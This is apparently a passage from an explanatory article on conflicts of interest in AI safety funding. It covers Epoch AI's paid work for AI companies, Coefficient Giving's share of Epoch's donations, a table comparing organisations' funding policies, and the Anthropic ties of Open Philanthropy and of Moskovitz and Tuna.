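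Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, does paid work for AI companies and discloses it. Its *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. Epoch AI looks for projects that it can publish with full editorial independence, and charges at least what industry consultants do so that it doesn't subsidise rich companies. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains when the industry it measures does well. It argues that these gains would come when its research matters most.

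The same list suggests that Epoch AI depends far more on Coefficient Giving than on any other donor. Coefficient Giving's donations since 2022 come to $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other listed donations with published amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96%. (This leaves out donations under $70,000 and the paid work, for which Epoch AI gives no amounts.)

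The table shows how differently organisations treat the two sources of money.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free model access | Refuses them | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment for projects | No published rule | October 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not covered by Transformer's report | No published policy | March 2026 |
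| Tarbell Center, Transformer's publisher | Refuses it from frontier AI developers | Refuses them | March 2026 |
| Longview | Refuses it, and gifts from founders and board members | No rule for ordinary staff | November 2026 |

Some donors think the conflict is tolerable. One Anthropic employee with shares has argued that owning them hardly affects their decisions, and that the good the money can do is worth the remaining risk. The employee had considered irrevocably pledging all of the shares to charity, mainly to reassure other people. Even if the shares hardly affect this employee's decisions, that may not help a reviewer whose readers doubt it. Transformer quoted a warning that groups funded from AI shares could come to look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

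The donors may also unintentionally favour work that suits their employer. Transformer wrote that groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to get much of the money, while those that test models or do alignment research could get a lot. Anthropic has written that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but an employee who agrees may still prefer to fund research that the company can use rather than a campaign against what it is building.

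### PauseAI US and the Anthropic stake

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In late 2025 she wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She believed the real reason was that not exploring one served Anthropic's interests. Her group's yearly budget was about $440,000, which Open Philanthropy could easily have paid.

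Her post gives no direct evidence of this motive. One reader replied that people can reasonably disagree about how the public would receive a pause campaign, how much safety work is possible inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore thought the disagreement went deeper, because many people in effective altruism assume they need good relations with AI companies. If she is right, a funder might refuse to fund her group in order to protect those relations, even if it didn't care about Anthropic's profits. Her group has also lost the backing of the international PauseAI organisation, as the title of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* indicates.

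But Elmore was right that Open Philanthropy had ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. When he earlier took a role without authority over grants, he said that nearly everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the value of the shares he was exposed to, though he didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

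Dustin Moskovitz also owned Anthropic shares in 2023, having invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes India estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025, or about 2% of the couple's personal and foundation wealth, so they had little to gain financially, by their own standards, from protecting Anthropic.

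The transfer prevents the couple from keeping the profit. Their charitable work still gains when Anthropic's shares rise, though, and people who want to give away nearly everything they own may care about that just as much as about personal profit. Selling the shares in early 2025 would have removed this conflict, but their charitable work would have missed the later rise in price.
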